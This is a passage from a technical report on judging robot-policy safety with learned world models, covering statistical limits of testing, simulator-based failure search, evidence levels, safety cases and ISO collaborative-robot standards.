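This error changes sign when the policy's actions are unlike those in the model's training data, so developers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. A new policy may well take such actions, and a correction based on older policies could then make the new policy's estimate worse.

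A correlation measured on only a few policies is also imprecise. With six policies, a measured correlation of 0.983 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.998, under the usual assumption that the policies are a random sample from a normal distribution. Correlations tend to be higher when the policies differ widely in skill. A model that easily separates a good policy from a very poor one may not show which of two good ones is better, which is the choice developers usually face before deployment.

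### Testing Gemini Robotics policies in hazardous scenes

Success rates also leave out harm that occurs while the robot completes its task. Choromanski and colleagues tested for such harm directly, using altered scenes that would be dangerous to set up with a real robot.

Gemini's image editor alters a scene by adding or changing objects in a photograph from the overhead camera. A version of Veo 2 then generates matching views for the robot's three other cameras. The policy runs in the simulator, starting from these images.

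Each safety scenario pairs an image with a request. Some dangerous requests are easy to recognise without a simulator, such as an instruction to pour bleach over an electronic device. Choromanski and colleagues left these out, since a separate program could reject them before the robot moved. They wanted scenarios in which the danger depends on what the policy does. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the candidates and kept only those that met all of these conditions:

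- The scene contains something that could be unsafe to handle, such as a knife, a hot object or a full glass.
- Recognising the danger requires both the image and the request.
- The scenario leaves a choice open. The request might fit several objects or destinations, some of them unsafe. An object might need a particular grip or path, as when a cup has to stay upright. Or a person might be in the workspace, where a wrong movement could injure them.

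The two unsafe behaviours reported in detail both came from the policy that had performed best in ordinary scenes. In one, a person's hand is near a red block and the request is "Quick, grab the red block!" The predicted video shows the gripper moving to the block and touching the hand. In the other, the robot has to close a laptop with scissors lying on it. It closes the lid without removing them, which could break the screen. A judge who checked only whether the laptop was closed would count this run as a success.

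The researchers then set up both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This is good evidence that the simulator can find real hazards before anyone is at risk. It doesn't show how reliably the simulator does so, because the study doesn't report how many scenarios the researchers ran, how many predicted hazards failed to appear on the real robot, or how many real hazards the simulator missed.

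Both hazards also depend mainly on where the arm goes, which video models predict much better than what happens to objects. A person watching the video could see that the scissors were still there, so the simulator didn't have to predict a cracked screen. Choromanski and colleagues say their model still has difficulty with contact, particularly with small objects. In one predicted video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else.

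### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a robot fetches the glass 20 times without a failure. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is p²⁰. A two-sided 95% confidence interval puts the lower limit where that chance is 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.83.

A policy that succeeds in all 20 of 20 trials could still fail about one time in six. The one-sided lower limit on its success rate, with a 5% chance of error, is 86%.

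Serious harm has to be far rarer than that. To show with 95% confidence that a harmful event happens in fewer than one task in 10,000, a developer needs n trials without one, where

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n ≈ 30,000. If the event happens once during the test, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials. At two minutes per trial, including the time to reset the table, 30,000 trials take 1,000 hours. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the robot's later work. Thirty thousand trials with one glass on one table would say little about a different kitchen.

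A world model makes large numbers of runs practical. *RoboWorld* reports that its whole evaluation took about 100 hours on one H100 graphics processor. At that rate, 30,000 runs would take about 720 hours, and a developer could divide the work among many processors. But the runs would put an upper limit only on how often the harm occurs in the model. If the model has never learned that glasses break, all 30,000 runs could finish without a broken glass, however hard the robot grips.

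### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A small number of real trials can correct the average error of a simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, introduced a method for this called SureSim. The developer runs the policy in n real scenes and simulates the same scenes. Let Yᵢ be the real result in scene i and fᵢ the simulated one, each scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. The developer also simulates N further scenes. The corrected success rate is

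μ̂ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

The first term is the average result of the additional simulated runs, and the second is the average difference between real and simulated results. If the simulator overestimates performance, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate.

For example, suppose the real robot succeeds in 30 of 50 paired trials. The simulator shows success in those 30 and in 4 trials where the real robot failed. The average difference, real minus simulated, is −4/50, or −8 percentage points. If 70% of 1,000 further simulated runs succeed, the corrected estimate is 62%.

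When the further scenes are independent of the paired ones, the variance of the estimate is

Var(μ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

Adding simulated runs shrinks only the first part, and shrinking the second requires more real trials. In the example, the variance is 0.21/1,000 + 0.0736/50, which gives a standard error of 4.1 points. With real trials alone, the standard error would be 6.9 points after 50 trials, and reaching 4.1 points would take about 143.

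The benefit disappears if the simulator is often wrong about individual scenes. Suppose it again shows 34 successes, but wrongly shows success in 10 trials and failure in 6. The average difference is still −8 points, so the corrected estimate doesn't change. The standard error is now 8.1 points, worse than using the real trials alone. The reason is that

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(Y, f),

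so the correction saves real trials only if real and simulated results tend to agree scene by scene. A high correlation between the average scores of several policies doesn't establish this. A simulator can rank eight policies correctly and still be poor at predicting which scenes will defeat one of them.

The method assumes that all the scenes are independent samples from the conditions in which the developer wants to know the success rate, and that the scenes for real trials are chosen at random. If the developer runs real trials only on easy scenes, the correction will be wrong for the hard ones. Each simulated scene must also be a copy of a real one, and the same procedure must be used to make every copy. The developer should not tune the simulator on the paired trials, because the measured difference would then be too small.

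SureSim doesn't require an unbiased simulator, which makes it attractive for learned models, but so far the evidence comes from a conventional physics simulator. Badithela and colleagues used it to evaluate a single-task policy and π₀, a general-purpose policy fine-tuned on several tasks. SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed for a similar confidence interval by 20% to 25%. In one case, the gap between simulation and reality was so large that simulation gave no benefit.

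These savings are useful for measuring ordinary success rates, but they don't solve the problem of measuring rare harm. If no injury occurs in the real or simulated runs of 50 paired trials, the measured correction is zero. But the real injury rate could still be as high as about 6%, no matter how many simulated runs the developer adds.

### Searching for bad outcomes

Developers can also search for failures deliberately, because random runs can easily miss unlikely ones, such as a spill. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) steers the world model's predictions towards such outcomes.

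Their method works with diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a video. Once the scene and the robot's actions are fixed, the starting noise determines which future the model predicts. StressDream searches for noise that produces a bad one:

1. The developer describes the outcome in words, for example "the coffee beans spill".
2. The world model generates a video from random noise.
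3. A vision-language model answers whether the video matches the description. The score is log p(yes) − log p(no), where p is the probability it gives each answer. If p(yes) rises from 1% to 90%, the score rises from −4.6 to 2.2.
4. The program calculates approximately how to change the noise to raise the score, makes a small change and generates a new video. It then repeats the process.

The robot's actions stay the same throughout, so the search tests whether those actions could end badly. An unrestricted search could produce noise unlike any in the model's training, and the resulting video might show an impossible spill. Seo and colleagues therefore add penalties that keep the noise statistically normal. The length of a noise vector with D numbers should be close to √D, which is about 1,000 for a driving model whose noise has a million numbers. Separate groups of numbers should be uncorrelated,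 and the noise should have no regular spatial pattern.

Suppose a robot releases an open bag. If it drops the bag from high above the table, the contents may spill, and the search should find a future in which they do. If it sets the bag down gently, a spill should be hard to find. The developer can then prefer the gentle action, even if the ordinary prediction looks fine for both.

Seo and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated car whose steering reverses at random in 20% of steps. Because they knew the car's true behaviour, they could work out which action sequences might lead to failure. StressDream steered predictions into failure only when it was possible. With larger video models for driving and robot manipulation, StressDream raised the share of failures detected from 54% to 94%. Using the results to favour safer actions increased a robot policy's success rate from 39% to 71%.

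The share of failures detected doesn't reflect false alarms, and a search steered towards spills could produce more false alarms. The penalties reduce this risk but don't measure how likely an outcome is. Noise that looks statistically normal can still lead to a future that would appear once in a million random samples. Developers therefore can't use the number of spills in steered runs to estimate how often the robot will spill.

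A failure found this way is still useful because the developer can check it by recreating the scene with a plastic cup or a dummy hand and running the same policy at low speed. If the failure happens again, the policy is unsafe in that scene, regardless of how accurate the world model is elsewhere. If repeated trials don't reproduce it, the developer may have found an error in the world model. The developer can also keep the scene as a test for later versions of the policy.

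Finding no failure is much weaker evidence than finding one, because the search may have stopped too early or the judge may have missed a failure. StressDream can also find only futures that the world model has learned to generate.

A simple calculation shows how little a clean result can change. Suppose that half of all new policies have a dangerous flaw, and that a search finds the flaw in 60% of those policies and never raises a false alarm. Among policies for which the search finds nothing, the share with the flaw is

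(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%.

The search lowered the risk from 50% to 29%, but 29% is still far too high for a robot that works near people. Repeating the search would reduce only the risk from flaws that can appear in the world model.

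## When simulated test results count as safety evidence

Before engineers accept results from an ordinary physics simulator, they decide whether it is good enough for the question they want to answer. Verification and validation supply the evidence, and accreditation is the official decision to accept the simulator for a stated use.

The US Department of Defense guide *Key Concepts of VV&A* (2001) bases verification, validation and accreditation on a simulation's intended use. DOT&E, the department's office for operational testing, requires the agency that runs the tests to set the acceptance criteria and make its own assessment. DOT&E must also agree to the accreditation plan before the agency carries it out. UN rules for automated driving, adopted in June 2026, similarly require manufacturers to show that their virtual testing tools are credible (UN News, 2026).

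Suppose engineers want to simulate how far the arm travels after a stop command. They limit the intended use to loads up to half a kilogram and speeds up to 0.25 metres per second. They then set a pass criterion. For example, the simulated distance must be within 5 mm of the measured one in at least 95 of 100 real stops. If the simulator passes, they can accredit it for this use. The accreditation doesn't cover spilled water, even if the simulator can render it.

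### Why a learned simulator reverses the position

A learned world model used to evaluate a robot's control policy is itself unproven, unlike an accredited physics simulator. Oefinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, call this the trust inversion. Engineers can check a physics simulator's parts separately and measure the remaining gap between simulation and reality. Oefinger and colleagues consider this gap impossible to measure for a generative model, because there are no real recordings to compare with the futures it generates.

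Paired executions, which run the same action in the learned model and on a real robot, measure the gap between simulated and real results only for the actions tested. For any other action, the model's accuracy has to be extrapolated. A physics simulator also has to extrapolate beyond its tests, but engineers have good reasons to expect the laws of motion to hold at an untested speed, and no comparable reason to expect a neural network's predictions to be accurate at that speed.

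In the Stanford policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) argue that rules for AI have mostly covered what a system generates and what it may do. World models also raise the question of whether the learned environment is valid, because every system trained or tested in it inherits its errors. They conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

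The risk that a simulated test will miss unsafe behaviour is greatest when developers use the same model for training and testing. If the model underestimates how easily water spills, a policy trained in it can learn to carry a glass of water too fast, and the model will then give that policy a good score. Wang and colleagues therefore accept a model's judgement as evidence only if the model is independent of the system being tested. 3D World Simulator proposes using its model for both training and testing. Testing in a second model would help only if that model didn't share the error, which is doubtful if both learned from the same recordings.

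Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* turns the brief's idea into a rule that deployers should establish that the environment is valid for the intended use before trusting any system that depends on it. Whether the rule applies depends on how the model is used, not on what type of model it is. For example, a model doesn't need this check when it draws a kitchen for an advertisement, but it does need it if its results will help to approve a robot.

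### The five-level ladder

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for world models used to test policies. A model has to satisfy each level before it can reach the next.

| Level | What the developer can claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| L0: image quality | The predicted world looks plausible | Scores for realistic images and smooth motion |
| L1: response to actions | Different actions produce correspondingly different predictions | Predictions that vary systematically with the commanded action |
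| L2: declared envelope | Results are valid under stated conditions and up to a stated prediction length | The declared envelope, a limit on drift, and a detector that refuses inputs from outside |
| L3: traceable failures | The developer can trace a failure to the model or to the policy | Recognisable signs of failure outside the envelope, and a procedure for separating the two causes |
| L4: agreement with reality | Within the envelope, success in the model predicts success in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

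For the robot that fetches a glass, a model passes L1 if commands to move left and right produce suitably different predictions, even if both are physically wrong. At L2, a model whose envelope covers only tumblers would have to reject a wine glass. L3 matters when the model predicts that the glass will fall, because the policy may have gripped it badly or the model may have wrongly predicted a slip. Running the same actions on the real robot with a plastic cup could help separate these causes. A good result in the model counts as safety evidence only at L4.

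L4 should probably require more than a correlation between simulated and real results. Oefinger and colleagues cite WorldGym as an example of such a correlation, but a world model can rank policies well and still badly overestimate their success rates. A safety claim also needs accurate success rates and agreement between simulated and real outcomes in individual scenes.

The ladder is a first proposal, and Oefinger and colleagues leave open whether its levels are sufficient and correctly ordered. They also acknowledge that there is no general method yet for defining an L2 envelope and detecting departures from it across different kinds of robot, and that the real failure data needed for L3 are scarce.

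### Vista and Epona on the lower levels

To try out the lower levels, Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They gave each model a path for the car to follow and had it generate a video. The test used 400 clips from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, with 50 for each of eight types of manoeuvre. A program called ACT-Estimator then worked out the car's manoeuvre and path from each generated video.

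| Level | Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Difference from real video, FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| L0 | Difference from real video, CD-FVD, which is more sensitive to faults in motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| L0 | Difference from real car paths, FTD (lower is better) | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| L1 | Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| L1 | Mean distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
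| L1 | Paths ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| L2 | Longest prediction with a mean error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |
| L2 | Growth of the mean error | 1.06 m/s | 0.53 m/s |

Vista scores better on both measures of video quality, but Epona follows commands better on every L1 measure. A developer who chose by image quality would therefore pick the model that more often shows the wrong manoeuvre.

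L1 is easy to pass. Both models pass because they show the commanded manoeuvre more often than the one time in eight expected by chance. Yet even Epona missed the commanded endpoint by 3 metres or more in 72% of clips, and both models were poor at starting and stopping.

The L2 limit is also generous. The 1.8 metres is half the width of a US traffic lane, but it applies to the error averaged over the whole prediction up to that time. If the average over the first h seconds is kh, the accumulated error is kh², and the error at time h is its rate of change,

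d(kh²)/dh = 2kh,

which is twice the average. At the end of its permitted time, each model's car would be about 3.4 metres from where it should be. Some of that distance may be along the lane, but a limit meant to keep the car in its lane should use the sideways error at each moment. It should also cover the worst clips, which the mean hides.

The test covers only two models, which differ in design, training data and size, so it can't show why the rankings reverse or how common this is. But one clear reversal is enough to show that measuring image quality can't replace testing how a model responds to actions. ACT-Estimator's mean error on real clips was 0.77 metres, small compared with the 2.2-metre gap between the models. However, the researchers generated Epona's videos themselves and took Vista's from an earlier benchmark, so the comparison isn't fully symmetrical.

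Oefinger and colleagues measured only L0, L1 and the prediction-length part of L2. For L2, they compared the predicted path with the command, not with a real car's motion. They didn't test whether either model could reject unfamiliar inputs, trace failures or predict real outcomes.

### Actions missing from the recordings

A model learns what an action does mainly from recordings in which someone took it or a similar one. Let μ(a | s) be the probability that the people or policies in the recordings took action a in state s, and π(a | s) the probability that the tested policy takes it. The recordings can directly support a test of π only if

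π(a | s) > 0 implies μ(a | s) > 0.

Oefinger and colleagues call the shortfall the action-coverage gap.

Even when the condition holds, coverage can be very thin. Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 moments in which the arm carries a glass, and the arm moves fast in 20 of them. A new policy moves fast half the time. To estimate that policy's results from the recordings alone, a statistician gives each moment the weight w = π/μ, which is 0.5/0.002 = 250 for fast moments and about 0.5 for slow ones. A standard measure of the remaining information is the effective sample size,

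(Σw)² / Σw² ≈ 80.

The 10,000 moments are worth about as much as 80 recorded under the new policy. A world model may do better by generalising from similar actions, but these recordings give developers little way to check whether it has generalised correctly.

A model can also mispredict the effects of actions that are common in its training data. Zou distinguishes predicting what usually accompanies a condition from predicting what would happen if someone changed it. For example, suppose human operators carry opaque cups slowly when they are full and quickly when they are empty. The full cups spill in 5% of runs and the empty ones never do. The cameras can't see inside the cups, so a model trained on the recordings may associate slow movement with spills and fast movement with safety. A planner using that model would then carry full cups quickly.

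More recordings of the same operators would repeat the pattern. The developers need to vary the speed independently of the contents, or record how full each cup is.

### Generated and reconstructed scenes

Some neural simulators reconstruct a recorded scene, for example by fitting 3D Gaussians to photographs of a street. Oefinger and colleagues consider these easier to validate because their main error is in appearance, which developers can partly measure against the original recording. The ladder is for models that generate new futures, whose learned dynamics are unproven.

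This distinction is less helpful for robot arms than for cars. A car drives through a street without changing most of it, but an arm picks things up. A reconstruction of a table shows where a glass stands but not how much it weighs or whether it will slip, so a developer has to add the physics from another source.

A 3D model with learned dynamics combines both kinds of simulator. 3D World Simulator encodes its first scene from camera data, so developers can check that scene as they would a reconstruction. Every later scene in a rollout is a prediction and needs the evidence set out in the ladder. Developers can validate the scanned background and the model of the robot's joints in the ordinary way, but this doesn't show that the learned motion of the objects is accurate. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model with explicit geometry can keep a scene consistent and still fail to capture how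 it changes.

### How far 3D World Simulator gets on the ladder

Neither Oefinger and colleagues nor the simulator's developers have placed 3D World Simulator on the ladder. The placement below is this report's own assessment, based on the developers' published results.

The model passes L0. Over 200-step rollouts on the six ALOHA tasks, its images scored 23.2 on PSNR, against 20.6 for the next-best model, and 0.24 on LPIPS, against 0.34. Its depth predictions were also the most accurate.

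The model in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* probably passes L1. Its predictions stayed closer to recorded object positions than those of the other models, and policies of different quality achieved different success rates in it. But recordings of one task tend to follow similar paths, so a model could score fairly well by predicting what usually happens. The paper doesn't describe a direct test, which would apply clearly different actions from the same starting scene and check whether the predictions differ from one another in the same way as real runs.

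It doesn't pass L2. The developers give the size of the workspace and the amount of training data (about 200 episodes and two hours for each task), which is a good start on an envelope, but they set no limits on objects, speeds or forces. They also average the error over 200 steps without stating the step at which it becomes too large. Those 200 steps would last 4 seconds at the model's running speed of 50 steps a second, but 20 seconds at the 10 frames a second of the recordings used to train policies, so an envelope should state its limit in seconds. On Deform360, the geometric error rose from 9.6 mm on objects used in training to 12.1 mm on new ones. This increase is modest, but the system has no reported way to recognise or refuse an object on which it would be much larger.

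For L3, the developers report no procedure for tracing failures, though one of their results shows the need for one. Policies that pushed a T-shaped block using a new camera view did slightly worse. The developers think the view was probably harder to work from and that the rendering was not to blame. They may be right, but to find out they would have to compare rendered images with images from a real camera in the same position.

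The simulator's results correlate strongly with real success rates on three tasks, which is the kind of evidence L4 requires. They can't count as L4 evidence yet, because without a declared envelope nobody knows which new policies and scenes the correlation applies to. The correlation is also with success, which is a loose measure of safety. An attempt to fold a cloth counts as a success if the gripper caught the edge and the cloth's outline overlaps the target by more than 60%, regardless of how the arms moved. The simulator is useful for choosing which policies to try next on these tasks, but its results can't yet support a claim that a policy is safe.

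### Building a case for the glass of water

A safety case must connect simulated test results to a claim about the whole robot. Engineers often draw this argument in Goal Structuring Notation, whose diagrams divide a top claim into sub-claims until each rests on a piece of evidence. The diagrams also record each claim's context and assumptions. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that starts with the claim that a control system is acceptably safe, divides it by hazard, and states the assumption that engineers have identified all the hazards.

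Researchers at the University of York have developed a method called AMLAS for the machine-learning part of a case. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages, which would apply to the glass as follows:

1. Define the model's role in the robot, its surroundings and the hazards it can contribute to.
2. Turn the robot's safety requirements into requirements for the model. "Do not scald the person" might become "predict at least 99% of spills one second ahead".
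3. Show that the training and test data cover those requirements, including failed grasps and wet glasses.
4. Justify the choice of model and training method.
5. Verify the trained model on data it has not seen.
6. Check that the model still meets the requirements inside the working robot.

Developers may have to repeat stages, for example by collecting more data after a model fails verification. AMLAS focuses on models trained in advance on examples with known answers, such as road sign detectors. A world model partly fits this description, because each recording supplies the correct next state for the action taken. Stage 3 is harder for a world model than for a sign detector, because the recordings don't show what would have happened after a different action.

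The top claim might be that "the arm can move a glass of water across this table, beside a seated person, with an acceptably low risk of injury and damage." *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* adds that such a claim must specify the robot, gripper, sensors, form of the actions, workspace and object types. Developers could also state these conditions in a form that software can check while the robot works. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes a model for this purpose that represents the conditions for safe operation and the causal links between them.

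Four sub-claims could support the top claim:

| Part | Sub-claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The scene includes every glass and hand within reach, in nearly its current position | Measured position errors for real glasses and moving hands, including hidden hands and failed cameras |
| Prediction | Within the envelope, the model rarely misses a slip, spill or collision | Paired executions of actions chosen by the planner, with false successes counted separately |
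| Action choice | The planner and safety filter reject actions that could cause harm | Tests of the complete system on dangerous proposals, including the rate of missed dangers |
| Fallback | If another part fails, the arm reaches a safe state without causing harm | Checks of the control software, and measured stops with full glasses |

The first three claims are not independent. Cao and Bansal trained a world model and a failure classifier for a simulated arm on 3,000 scripted runs, of which 1,286 ended in failure. Even with that many failures in the data, ordinary errors in the world model misplaced the safety filter's boundary between safe and unsafe states. Evidence that the filter uses its inputs correctly therefore can't support the claim about action choice unless the claim about prediction also holds.

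Formal methods can support part of the fallback claim. Yan and colleagues translate written requirements into statements that a model checker can test against a model of the robot's controller. The checker searches the states the controller can reach for violations. It could show, for example, that a refusal by the world model always leads to the stopping routine. When the controller changes, the method can rerun the checks and update the evidence. But these checks can't show that the world model will refuse when it should, or that the water will stay in the glass as the arm stops.

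Prediction is the least reliable step, especially predicting whether the grip will hold. In published tests, models often predicted that a grasp would succeed when the real one failed, and the 3D models described here have no reported rate of such errors for a drinking glass. Sensing is almost as unreliable, because depth cameras measure glass very poorly.

If the argument needs all four sub-claims, strong evidence for the other three can't make up for weak evidence about prediction. If a developer is 95% confident in each of those three and 50% confident in prediction, confidence in all four together can't exceed 50%. The developer can, however, change the argument so that the claim about injury relies on a fallback that works even when the prediction is wrong. The model would then have to support only the claim about spills and breakages, where mistakes are usually less serious.

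### The objection that safety cases justify decisions already made

Critics object that a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and then gathers support for it. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

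Developers can easily produce selective evidence with world models by trying many models, benchmarks and prediction lengths, then reporting only the combination that looks best. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing any one test, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. A company may also have the only suitable simulator for its robot. Zhang and colleagues warn that a public agency buying such a system may be unable to tell whether it is robust or works only under conditions the seller chose.

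The reply is that a company that has already made up its mind will be biased with or without a safety case, but a written case at least states its assumptions so that someone else can challenge them. This is a good reply only if the challenger has real power. Zhang and colleagues want independent evaluators to choose the test conditions as well as run the tests, and Stanford Law School asks who can stop deployment if the evidence proves inadequate. The ladder has no level for independent evaluation or for the authority to stop deployment.

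Agreeing on the criteria with an outside assessor in advance also helps, because the developer then can't relax them after seeing the results without the assessor noticing. Suppose they agree to reject the model if more than 2 of 100 failed real grasps look successful in its predictions. This rule rejects the model about 88% of the time if the true rate of such errors is 5%, but only about 8% of the time if the true rate is 1%.

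The safety case also has to remain open to revision if contrary evidence appears once the robot is at work. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* recommends logging near misses, unnecessary human interventions and "unsafe successes", in which the robot completes the task but breaks an unstated rule. If the arm delivers the glass after brushing the person's sleeve, the run raises the robot's success rate but should be treated as evidence against the safety case's claim about action choice. Stanford Law School also calls for a time-stamped record of what the robot sensed, the state it inferred, its actions and the model versions it used. With that record, investigators could start to work out whether the sleeve was missing from the model's scene, the model predicted its movement wrongly, or the planner allowed the contact.

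## Protection that does not depend on the model, and the rules that require it

A developer who cannot show that a world model's predictions are reliable can still limit how badly the robot can hurt someone. Makers of industrial robots were doing this long before learned models existed. They limit the arm's speed, force and reach, and add certified hardware that can stop the arm regardless of what the planning software predicts.

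ISO's 2016 specification for robots that share space with people, ISO/TS 15066, covers four methods, which appear in the contents list of iTeh Standards' *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*:

- In a monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared area.
- In hand guiding, the robot moves only as a person directs it by hand.
- In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance to the person, and the robot slows or stops before that distance becomes too small.
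- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch the person, but too weakly to injure them.

None of these methods requires predicting what the glass will do. A speed monitor, for example, measures the arm's speed and stops the arm if it exceeds a fixed limit.

### How reliable a stop has to be

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related controls on machines, assigns each safety function a performance level from a to e. The level limits how often the function may fail dangerously, for example when an emergency stop button does not work. On average, a function may fail dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours at level b, once in a million at level d and once in ten million at level e.

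ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, changed its requirements in 2025. Very weak robots now form a separate class, whose controls usually need only performance level b, according to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions. Most robots are in the other class, which has stricter requirements. The older edition often required level d for every function, according to *More safety for humans and machines*, published by the safety-sensor maker SICK. The 2025 edition bases the level for each function, such as the emergency stop or speed monitoring, on the actual risk.

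Engineers can reach level d with simple parts. They know how often relays and switches wear out, and they can install two circuits that check each other and can each cut the motors' power. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a function fails less than once in a million hours, they would need about 3 million hours without a failure, or 340 years with one robot.

A large neural network's dangerous errors come from what it learned, not from wear like a relay's. If the network misses a hand in a grey glove, every robot with the same network will probably miss it too, so a second copy adds no protection. In ordinary safety software, engineers control design faults by writing a specification, dividing the program into small modules and testing each module against its requirement. In a network with a billion parameters, they can't point to the part that implements "stop if a hand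 is within 50 cm". Retraining can change every parameter, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

Level d also requires very high accuracy. A learned filter that makes 15 decisions a second makes 54,000 an hour, so it could make only about one dangerous error in 54 billion decisions. In its simplest simulated test, the Latent Safety Filter described earlier wrongly labelled 0.3% of states as safe. That rate is more than 100 million times higher than the one level d allows, although the two are not directly comparable because many wrong labels would not lead to an accident.

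### How far away a person has to be

ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for the minimum distance between a moving robot and a person. IBF Solutions notes that ISO 10218-2:2025 has absorbed the specification's content. If both speeds stay constant until the robot brakes, the distance is

S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + C + Z.

Here vₕ is the person's speed and vᵣ is the robot's speed towards them. Tᵣ is the time from the sensor reading to the start of braking, Tₛ is the time the robot then needs to stop, and B is the distance it covers while braking. C allows for how far a hand can reach into the area before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

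Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm stops in another 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres, and C and Z add up to 0.2 metres. The distance is

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 m.

More than half of this distance comes from the person's own movement. An extra 0.2 seconds of computing adds (1.6 + 1) × 0.2, or about 0.5 metres, because the person and the robot both keep moving.

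The decision to stop therefore can't depend on a slow model. A learned filter that takes 40 milliseconds adds about 10 cm, but a planner that takes three seconds adds almost 8 metres. A human supervisor who takes one second to press a stop button adds 2.6 metres.

3D World Simulator models a box 52 cm along its longest side and 67 cm between opposite corners. A person 1.09 metres from the arm is therefore outside the box, wherever the arm is inside it. By the time a hand appears in the model's scene, the person is already too close for an arm moving at 1 m/s. Sensors that cover a larger area must measure the distance to the person instead. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross describe speed and separation monitoring as provided by external observer systems in the robot's work area.

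Slowing the arm reduces the distance. The table uses the same assumed reaction time, braking strength and margins as before, and leaves out the time the arm needs to speed up and slow down when carrying the glass.

| Speed of the arm | Stopping time | Required distance | Time to carry a glass 60 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.09 m | 0.6 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.69 m | 1.2 s |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.51 m | 2.4 s |

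Even at 0.25 m/s, the arm has to stop before it comes within half a metre of the person. A reaching hand can move faster than 1.6 m/s. According to the trade publication Drives and Controls, ISO 13855:2024, a standard on where to place protective sensors around machines, includes an approach speed of 2 m/s. At that speed, the distance in the original example rises to 1.25 metres.

An arm that hands a glass to someone at the same table therefore has to rely on power and force limiting for the last part of the movement. This method works best when the contact surface is smooth and rounded. A push of 50 newtons produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 5 square centimetres, but 1,000 newtons per square centimetre through a broken edge with an area of 0.05 square centimetres. A force limit that makes a bare gripper safe may not make it safe when it holds a cracked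 glass.

### When one fault disables both the robot and its safeguard

A safeguard protects people only if it still works when the planner is wrong. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives an example in which a pallet blocks the view of a camera shared by a control model and a separate safety layer. The safety layer may then approve the control model's action because both have the same mistaken picture of the scene. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and the safeguard meant to catch its errors.

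Let p be the chance that each of two systems misses a hand, and β the share of those misses that come from a cause they have in common. The chance that both miss it is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If p is 1 in 1,000 and the systems share no causes of failure, both miss the hand once in a million cases. If β is 10%, both miss it about once in 10,000 cases, which is 100 times as often. A third system with the same shared weakness would hardly help, because βp would stay the same.

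In the robot that fetches a glass, many things could cause the planner and the safeguard to fail together. Both might use the same depth cameras, calibration file or computer, or models trained on the same recordings.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a similar chain of errors in a warehouse. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a margin of 0.2 metres, but an obstruction leaves only 0.8 metres that the robot can reliably treat as clear. The planner proposes a shortcut anyway, and a low-level controller may accept it because it uses the same out-of-date map. The stopping distance also leaves out people's movement. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s would cover another 1.6 metres in the second it takes the robot to react and stop.

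Stanford Law School suggests adding sensors, moving cautiously when something blocks the view, or physically restricting the workspace. For the arm at the table, several safeguards could work without the cameras:

| Safeguard | Why a blocked camera doesn't disable it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain along the table edge | It uses its own beams, and a blocked beam stops the arm | It also stops the arm when the person rests a hand on the table |
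| Laser scanner on another side of the table | It has its own viewpoint and processor | It scans a flat plane and can miss a hand above it |
| Force or torque limits in the joints | They need no information about where the person is | They act only after contact |
| Mechanical stops that limit the arm's reach | They need no sensor or power | They can also prevent the arm from handing over the glass |

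The light curtain also has the advantage that anything blocking a beam triggers a stop, whereas a blocked camera can make a hidden hand look like free space. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires this kind of design for protective devices. If one of their components fails or is missing, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start.

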